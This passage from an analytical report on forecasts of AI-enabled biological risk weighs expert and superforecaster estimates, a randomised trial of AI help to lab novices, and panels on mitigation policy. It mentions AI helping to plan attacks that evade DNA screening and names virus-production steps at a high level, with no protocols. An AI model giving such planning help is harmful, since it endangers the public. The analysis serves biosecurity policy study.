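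Not every provider has to screen, either. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial providers must do so before the risk falls meaningfully, and argues that screening can then work well as long as outsiders can't tell which companies do it. An attacker who has to guess may be deterred, or may approach one that screens and be noticed.

If the effect is small until four-fifths of providers take part, as this estimate suggests, a law with wide exemptions or weak enforcement might deliver much less than a proportional share of the benefit. FRI's participants forecast the risk with a legal requirement in force, and each had to judge how well companies would comply. A participant who assumed strict inspections would have been forecasting the effect of a different policy from one who assumed that nobody would check companies' paperwork.

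AI could also weaken the screening. Righetti lists three kinds of help that would make future systems dangerous: identifying pathogens capable of causing an epidemic, teaching laboratory skills, and helping to plan an attack, which includes evading defences such as screening. FRI's scenario mentions only people's ability to make influenza virus. A participant who assumed that AI would be equally good at helping to plan an attack would have had reason to trust screening less without the rules on AI models. This is another way the two measures might depend on each other.

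One weakness of the rules on AI models is that they cover only the most advanced ones. As the technology improves, less advanced models may gain abilities that only the leading models had a year or two earlier. If developers are allowed to release those models openly, the rules delay access to the abilities but don't prevent it. In a forecast for 2028 alone, a two-year delay might be nearly as effective as a permanent barrier, but the same rules would look less effective in a forecast for 2035.

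### A separate estimate from a model of lone attackers

FRI's participants gave their overall judgment, while Righetti, a co-author of the FRI study who works at the research non-profit GovAI, made his own estimate by multiplying separate quantities. He considered only individuals and very small groups who set out to start an epidemic. His model includes the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would try, the share the authorities would stop, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

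The 10% in the model's AI scenario differs from the 10% in FRI's milder scenario. Righetti assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it can also help plan an attack. FRI's scenario concerned 10% of non-experts and did not mention planning.

| Annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Without the AI abilities | With them, before safeguards |
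|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In the model, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes they would be less likely to attempt an attack than those who have one.

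These results make FRI's numbers look less arbitrary, since a different method also produces a baseline of at most a few tenths of a percent and an increase of several times, but they do not independently confirm them. Righetti drew partly on a forecasting survey that FRI helped him run, and his estimate leaves out states, larger groups and accidents. His reviewers were also very unsure, with a median 90% range of 0.01% to 1% without the AI abilities and 0.1% to 3.3% with them, so the two ranges overlap from 0.1% to 1%.

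The model is mainly useful here for showing where safeguards would act. Restrictions on AI reduce the number of people who can make a virus, and screening stops a larger share of them. Because the model multiplies its terms, measures that act on different terms would work independently, as in the middle column of the earlier table. Righetti concludes that safeguards could lower the risk significantly, but the 1.0% estimate is for a world without new safeguards.

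### The Virology Capabilities Test

Participants in the FRI study also forecast how the risk would change, without any safeguards, in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. One scenario concerned the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or an AI system can troubleshoot virology experiments. It assumed that an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test in the first three months of 2026. Under that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline. Several other scenarios led to increases of similar size.

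Oddly, participants gave a higher forecast for a world in which AI reaches a certain test score than the 1.25% they gave for one in which half of non-experts can actually make influenza virus. The difference may be noise, because participants disagreed widely. It may also arise because an AI system that matches top virologists could help trained biologists as well as amateurs. Participants may also have treated an early success on the test as a sign of fast progress. If they had expected it in the 2030s, hearing that it had happened by early 2026 would suggest that AI in 2028 would be well beyond that level.

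The median respondent thought AI would match the best team of virologists only after 2030. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the size of the forecast increase in risk led the researchers to test what AI could already do. With SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, they compared AI models with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the forecast and more than five years earlier than the median respondent expected.

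FRI thinks AI has probably also met a second of its thirteen conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compared 27 models on eight biology tests, provides similar evidence. It reports that o3 scored twice as well as virology experts on the VCT's text-only questions. That is an easier standard than FRI's, which required AI to equal the best team, not the average expert.

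The superforecasters made the same error despite their strong record on geopolitical questions. In the XPT, the two groups had disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but in this study both expected AI to progress far more slowly than it did.

The condition for the higher forecast has been met, but the median expert should not necessarily replace 0.3% with 1.5%. A conditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster would infer from the condition, and much of that can now be checked directly. If experts assumed that a system with top marks on the VCT could also guide people well in a real laboratory, evidence that it could not should lower their forecast. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned that a randomised trial had found no significant benefit to novices from AI. The later panel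 had different members and used a slightly wider definition of the harm, but its answers suggest that experts did not simply move to 1.5% once AI had passed the test.

### What the timing error means for the safeguards

The safeguard forecasts were conditional on AI having the ability, so a mistake about when AI would acquire it does not make them less accurate. An expert who expected the ability in 2027 and one who expected it in 2040 could both answer 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. o3's score also did not meet the condition, because answering questions about experiments falls far short of enabling half of non-experts to carry them out.

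The error matters more for how much the safeguards are worth today. Leaving aside any benefit from screening in worlds where AI lacks the ability, the expected reduction is the chance of the ability multiplied by 0.85 points:

| Chance that AI has the ability by 2028 | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 points |
| 20% | 0.17 points |
| 50% | 0.43 points |

If an expert had expected AI to progress too slowly and corrected her forecast from 5% to 20%, she would value the same safeguards four times as highly without changing her mind about how well they work.

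The mistake could still affect the safeguard forecasts indirectly. People who underestimated how quickly AI would master virology questions may also have underestimated how quickly it would learn to evade screening, or how soon open models would catch up with closed ones. If so, the true risk with safeguards would be higher than 0.4%. They could also have overestimated the risk, since better AI might improve screening and help developers detect misuse. The VCT result doesn't show which effect is larger.

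Faster progress also leaves governments less time to pass the laws. Participants had to assume that the safeguards were in force, so their forecasts don't reflect whether governments would act before AI could teach novices to make a virus. Timing is crucial for closed weights because a developer can't recall copies of weights it has published. If a ban on publishing weights came into force after an open model had gained that ability, the model would stay in circulation.

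## What accuracy checks and a laboratory trial showed, 2025 to 2026

Superforecasters and biosecurity experts roughly agreed about the safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics, but superforecasters and experts gave different estimates of the danger from AI as a whole, so readers still have to choose which to use. By 2025 there was some evidence about which group forecasts better, because the first XPT questions had answers and a laboratory trial had measured something both groups had tried to predict.

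### Scores from the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions on AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and other subjects had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

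Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
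| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results count as separate pieces of evidence, the ratios between the two columns multiply (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), and the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to miss all four. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

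Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already reached a similar ranking in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He placed the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd above both. The real scores for 2024 weren't known yet, so he used Metaculus's estimates, but FRI's later scoring also placed the experts above the superforecasters. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. If so, following the field closely gave them a real advantage, but their better scores are little evidence of how well they judge events decades away.

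Superforecasters came closer than experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but they were more accurate only on AI.

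Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On questions like these, combining forecasts helps more than choosing the right group, though even the combined forecasts did no better than extending the trend.

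FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants saw less long-run danger. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But participants with better reciprocal scores had given lower estimates of risk. Someone who predicts colleagues' forecasts well may therefore be no better at predicting events, which weakens the case for using reciprocal scores where outcomes are missing. The lack of correlation with accuracy is also weak evidence, because 38 questions can't separate skill from luck very well, and a noisy measure of skill could hide a real relationship.

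### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to measure how much AI helps people who have little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

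Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, a common laboratory tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

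Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. About 69% of them succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They designed that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

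The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a moderate one. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing them.

The models available included OpenAI's o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test a few months earlier. But novices in the trial could not turn the models' knowledge into finished experiments. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A forecaster who knew the test scores but nothing about how beginners cope with lab work would probably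 have overestimated how much AI would help in the trial.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The last two columns of the table show their median forecasts with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
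|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. The superforecasters were nearly right about the group without AI, but their forecast for the group with AI was three times the actual success rate. Chance is a poor explanation for that error, because if the true rate had been 16%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial's designers had expected higher success rates than the median forecaster did, and chose the number of participants by assuming that 19% would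 succeed without AI and 40% with it.

All of the groups guessed too high, but their ranking is less certain. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of FRI's simulated redraws of the panel. When FRI scored individuals on 12 questions with known answers, the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. One possible explanation, which the survey did not test, is that virologists find it hard to remember how difficult their routine work is for a beginner.

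The trial produced results with and without AI at the same time, so forecasters' estimates of AI's effect could be compared with a measured effect, which nobody can do for forecasts of a policy's effect.

The superforecasters best predicted how many people would succeed, but they were not clearly better than the virologists at predicting how much AI would contribute. They expected AI to add 8 percentage points to the success rate, and the virologists expected 10. A standard calculation puts the true difference between about −9 and +6 points, so both forecasts were too high. The virologists came closer in relative terms, since they expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The trial is too small to rule out either ratio, and comparing group medians may not show what a typical virologist believed.

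### How the results changed forecasts of an outbreak

FRI also asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later it told them the trial's results, showed them one another's forecasts, and asked again. Sixty-five of the original 77 replied, and their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues count 26 of the 65 forecasters as lowering their forecast, 30 as leaving it unchanged and nine as raising it. This does not support their summary that most forecasters revised slightly downwards. The median change was zero, even though the group's median forecast fell by a third. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best responded similarly. Six lowered their forecasts, eight kept them and one raised theirs, while the median forecast among the 15 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

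It was reasonable for forecasters to change their estimates of an outbreak so little. The trial measured what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, while an outbreak in 2028 could start with a trained biologist, a state programme or a laboratory accident. Forecasters did lower their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that novices are probably the wrong people to study, because help for experts matters more and comes sooner. On that view, even a large effect on novices would reveal little about the worst dangers.

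The forecasts also moved closer together. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey. Parry and colleagues describe that range as notably narrower in the second, but they give no new figures.

They credit both the trial's results and seeing other people's forecasts. The survey can't show how much each contributed, because everyone received both. Separating the two effects would take four groups: one shown only the results, one shown only the other forecasts, one shown both, and one shown neither. The last group is needed because three months of other news could also change people's minds. With 65 respondents, each group would have had about 16 people, too few to measure a change in the range reliably. The range could also have narrowed because some of the 12 people who dropped out had held extreme views.

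Participants in the XPT spent months looking at one another's forecasts of extinction from AI and hardly converged, which suggests that hard evidence, rather than exposure to other forecasts, narrowed the range here. But people may hold firmer views about extinction than about an outbreak in 2028, and be less willing to move towards the group median. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. If forecasters mainly copied the group median, the narrower range contains no more information about outbreaks than the wider one did.

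### Why a fivefold uplift would only double the risk

FRI asked its forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. Given this fivefold "uplift" (researchers' term for the help that AI gives), the median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which FRI rounds to a doubling. If half the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% forecast in the 2025 safeguards study if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

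The risk rises less than the skill because novices account for only part of it. Suppose the danger from novices grows in proportion to their success rate and every other source of danger stays the same. If novices contribute *n* percentage points to the original 0.3%, then:

(0.3 − *n*) + 5*n* = 0.7, so *n* = 0.1

On these assumptions, novices account for 0.1 points of the original 0.3% risk, and the other 0.2 points come from elsewhere. A tenfold uplift, from 5% to 50%, would raise the total to 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3%, though few of them can have done this calculation. By the same calculation, the real trial should have caused little alarm. Its pooled estimate of 1.4-fold uplift would raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.34%, and the top of its range, 2.6-fold, would raise it to 0.46%.

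The calculation attributes the whole increase to novices, which probably overstates their part. A fivefold uplift by 2026 would be a sign that AI had improved quickly, and models that could teach a beginner to make a virus would probably help trained biologists too. The 0.7% forecast is therefore conditional on AI capabilities, and some of the extra 0.4 points may come from other effects of more capable AI, such as help to trained biologists. A rule that kept only novices from using such models could lower the risk by less than 0.4 points.

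Forecasters did not expect uplift on that scale soon. After learning that they had overestimated the trial's results, they cautiously predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores, and Parry and colleagues leave open whether laboratory skill will also exceed forecasts.

### The argument over whom to trust

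Superforecasters earned their title by staying accurate when scored repeatedly, so they have had to face their errors more than most experts have. But their record is mostly on geopolitical questions. They had no overall advantage over the experts in the XPT, and their lead in the laboratory survey could have been due to chance.

Feedback does not always improve forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, whereas superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The comparison is not quite fair to the superforecasters, because many of the poor forecasts came from the forecasting platform Hypermind. One participant recalled in a comment on Steinhardt's post that Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty people could express the year before. Steinhardt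 adds that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better informed than their colleagues. He had also based his earlier, lower opinion of experts on hallway conversations, where people had no reason to be careful.

Another argument against the experts is that people's beliefs about the various risks were correlated in the XPT, as Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't give anyone a reason to fear nuclear war, so someone who is unusually worried about both may be expressing a general view of how fragile the world is. That person's expertise in AI would then be a weaker reason to trust their forecast of AI risk.

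But the correlation applies equally to people who are relaxed about everything, so it can't show whether the worried or the relaxed are closer to the truth. Some correlation is also sensible, because governments that would handle a dangerous AI system badly would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly too. If pessimism were simply a bias, the more pessimistic participants might have scored worse on the short-run questions, but FRI found no sign of that.

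The experts' best argument is that superforecasters underestimated AI, and the accuracy scores support this for the speed of AI progress. But forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging what a given level of ability will let people or AI systems do in the world. In the laboratory trial, which tested that kind of judgment, specialists overestimated success rates by more than superforecasters did. Superforecasters may therefore estimate AI risk too low because AI is improving faster than they think, while experts may estimate it too high because they expect test scores to turn into real-world effects too easily.

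That conclusion calls for caution because the specialists in the survey studied viruses and biosecurity. The AI experts who gave a 3% chance of extinction in the XPT were different people forecasting a different kind of harm. Laboratory work also depends unusually heavily on hands-on skill. An AI system that attacks computers or persuades people would not face the same obstacle, so the trial gives much less reason to doubt experts' forecasts about those dangers.

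### Accuracy on short-run questions and skill at policy effects

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends keeping separate records of how well researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets do on near-term questions, to help decide how much weight their long-range forecasts deserve. Such records would be useful for questions about the pace of AI, but they could mislead if applied to estimates of what a policy would achieve.

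The rule that assumes nothing will change did at least as well as individual forecasters on the XPT's short-run questions. But it would predict the same risk with or without a licensing law, or any other policy. A method that contains no information about policy can therefore score well, and so can a person who mainly expects little to happen.

Accurate overall forecasts can also hide opposite opinions about a policy. Two hypothetical forecasters could both give a screening law a 90% chance of passing and some accident a 10% chance of happening, while one believes the law would make the accident less likely and the other believes the opposite.

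| | Risk with the law | Risk without the law | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10% |
| Second forecaster | 9% | 19% | 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 19% = 10% |

The first forecaster thinks the law does nothing, and the second thinks it cuts the risk by more than half. Their scores on the unconditional question will always be identical. If the law passes, their conditional forecasts of 10% and 9% will be too close to distinguish by score. They mainly disagree about what would happen without the law, which nobody will observe in that case.

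Track records therefore can't settle whose estimate of a policy to believe, and the reasons behind the estimate matter more. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. Others can check parts of a mechanism, such as whether DNA sellers catch suspicious orders. The same difficulty applies to AI forecasters. Several are now statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

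Experiments could test some of those pieces directly. Researchers can randomly assign people to use models with or without a safeguard, though they can't randomly assign AI laws to countries. Active Site's trial did not make this comparison, because every participant with access to AI used models without safety filters. A third group using the same models with filters on would have shown how much of any uplift the filters remove, and forecasters could have been scored on their predictions of that effect.

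## Panels on mitigation, legal measures and the speed of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can run such an experiment on a national law, so estimates of what governments could achieve still rely on asking people. Three panels that reported in 2026 asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives probabilities of harm with and without mitigation but does not name the mitigations. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) names the measures but reports ratings instead of probabilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth wave of LEAP, in which participants gave probabilities of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, without conditioning on any policy.

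### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The University of Queensland and MIT ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. More than two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine people worked at leading AI companies.

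The study had no superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they accept that the probabilities may be less accurate as a result. Some panellists volunteered through a public form, and these volunteers may worry more about AI risk than their colleagues do.

Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the panel for a single risk ranged from 34 of the 272 experts for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% probability of a catastrophe. The published figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most over how many points to put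 at the top of the scale.

A harm counted as catastrophic, the top level, if it killed more than a million people, cost over $100 billion, left several countries without power, or led to a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy worldwide. In the XPT, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, although AI accounts for only part of those losses. An expert who added up five years of losses could give a much higher probability than one who pictured a single disaster.

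The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if nobody takes further precautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a roughly 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. But some of the 21% may reflect very expensive cyberattacks that kill few people, and the published averages don't separate these from catastrophes that kill many.

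It would also be a mistake to combine the estimates for separate risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap by definition. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own goals.

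A Delphi study should reveal whether people change their minds after seeing one another's reasons, but the paper by Saeri and colleagues doesn't show whether this exchange raised the forecasts, lowered them or brought them closer together. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The paper gives final figures, and none of the 14 files in its supplement compares the rounds. The team has put the study's data online, so others can start there to make the comparison.

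### What "pragmatic mitigations" would achieve

The experts gave every forecast for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address it. This table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks, and the reductions calculated from those averages.

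| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
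| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues round the figures for the second scenario to whole percentages, so each share could be about three points higher or lower. In every row, the mitigations remove roughly 40% to 60% of the risk. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and environmental harm (12%) and unemployment and inequality (11%) also stayed above 10%.

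The business-as-usual scenario describes a world without new measures, but the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario is much vaguer. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept its description short because they feared that a number, such as a share of national income to spend on safety, would anchor people on something that even specialists could not interpret. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies as a result. If one expert had voluntary testing in mind and another a licensing law, the 9.5-point reduction for dangerous capabilities is an average over both. The figures do not show which measures each expert had in mind, so the reduction cannot be tied to a specific policy that a legislature could pass. FRI's epidemic study produced a larger relative reduction, of 68%, but its participants had three specific requirements to consider.

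The word "cost-effective" is also a problem, because a measure that does nothing cannot be cost-effective. Asking experts to suppose that governments make cost-effective efforts came close to asking them to suppose that the efforts work. The experts still had to judge how well the efforts would work, but their forecasts of risk were almost certain to fall by some amount.

Saeri and colleagues also urge caution in comparing the risks with one another. If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 9 percentage points and a 6% risk by only 2.7, although the measures worked equally well on both. Larger falls could therefore reflect higher starting risks, but they could also mean that experts consider those risks easier to reduce or that work on reducing them has already begun. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

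Some differences remain even when reductions are measured relative to the baseline. Competitive dynamics has the lowest baseline in the table but the largest relative fall, while power centralization starts higher and falls least. The scenario may explain part of this, because if companies and governments are all making sensible efforts on safety, they have to some extent stopped racing, which removes some of the danger before any particular measure takes effect. Power centralization might persist because, as one of the experts argued, the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The panels are small, though, and the 95% intervals under business as usual run from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

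Averages avoid the earlier problem with comparing two medians, but an average fall can still come from a minority. Three invented experts might give these answers for dangerous capabilities:

| Expert | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 5% |
| C | 57.5% | 29% |
| Average | 21.5% | 12% |

The averages match the published ones, but two of the three think the mitigations have no effect on the chance of catastrophe. The real panel was probably less lopsided. Saeri and colleagues tested the change in expected severity, which accounts for all five levels, and found a large and statistically significant drop for every risk. Most experts therefore expected less harm overall. It is harder to tell how many expected a lower chance of catastrophe.

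The comments on misalignment were more pessimistic than the average forecast. In the third round, experts saw a summary of twelve comments, in which several people doubted that pragmatic measures would be enough and one expected only a relatively small reduction in risk. Yet the average probability of a catastrophe from misalignment fell by nearly half under those measures. The twelve comments may not represent all 125 experts, or people may have found it easier to enter a lower number for the second scenario than to explain what would cause the reduction.

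Saeri and colleagues argue that governments and companies need to do much more, because many risk management frameworks, including US dam safety guidelines, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Engineers can check their estimates against records of dam failures, whereas the AI figures are the opinions of a self-selected panel about a mixture of deaths, financial losses and political harm. Saeri and colleagues may still be right that more needs to be done, but the 10% threshold supports that conclusion less strongly than it would support a decision to repair a dam.

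MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, concludes that developers' voluntary action is not enough without rules and enforcement. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public as most exposed. The team then argues that a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit, so it needs outside pressure. The conclusion doesn't come from the forecasts, and the team didn't ask the experts to choose between binding rules and voluntary measures.

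### RAND's ratings of legal measures

Romanosky and colleagues put that choice to a panel, which preferred the voluntary measures. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an online Delphi study in January and February 2025 with 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy. Over three rounds, the experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead AI developers to reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

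| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on who may take part in AI development or use |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

The experts were uncertain about the desirability and feasibility of most of the 11 categories, and by the end of the study they were more sceptical that most of them were feasible. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop were similarly pessimistic. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

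These ratings cannot be converted into probabilities of catastrophe. An expert can think a measure would work very well and still rate it as unpromising because she expects Congress never to pass it. A hypothetical expert who puts the risk at 4% might think mandatory audits would halve it but have a 5% chance of becoming law. She might rate voluntary standards higher if she thinks they have an 80% chance of wide adoption, even though they would remove only a twentieth of the risk.

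| Measure | Reduction if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits | 2 points | 5% | 0.10 points |
| Voluntary standards | 0.2 points | 80% | 0.16 points |

A campaigner with no influence over Congress might reasonably promote voluntary standards, since they offer the larger expected reduction. But a congressional majority that could pass either measure should prefer the audits, which are estimated to be ten times as effective. RAND's ranking is therefore a poor guide for the people with the most power to change what is feasible.

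President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, including a reporting requirement, in January 2025, the month the study began. This may have made experts doubt that stricter requirements would follow. Their growing scepticism could also have come from reading one another's reasons. RAND published the results in March 2026, when the judgments were more than a year old.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published a month before RAND's began, had quite different results on audits. It asked specialists about 27 measures, and three stood out: third-party audits of models before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and the reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information. In all four areas of risk that the survey covered, more than 60% of respondents agreed that each of the three was effective. More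 than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

The two surveys may differ on audits partly because they asked different questions. The earlier one asked whether measures would be effective and technically feasible. RAND asked whether they were desirable and feasible as law and policy, where opposition in Congress or the burden on companies would count against a measure. RAND also asked specifically about mandatory audits, and a company can hire a third party to audit its models without any law. Both panels favored disclosing risks. RAND's experts may therefore have objected more to making audits compulsory than to audits themselves, although the panels had different members, which could also explain some of the difference. Neither survey shows by how many percentage points an audit would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

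### LEAP's forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI returned to probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

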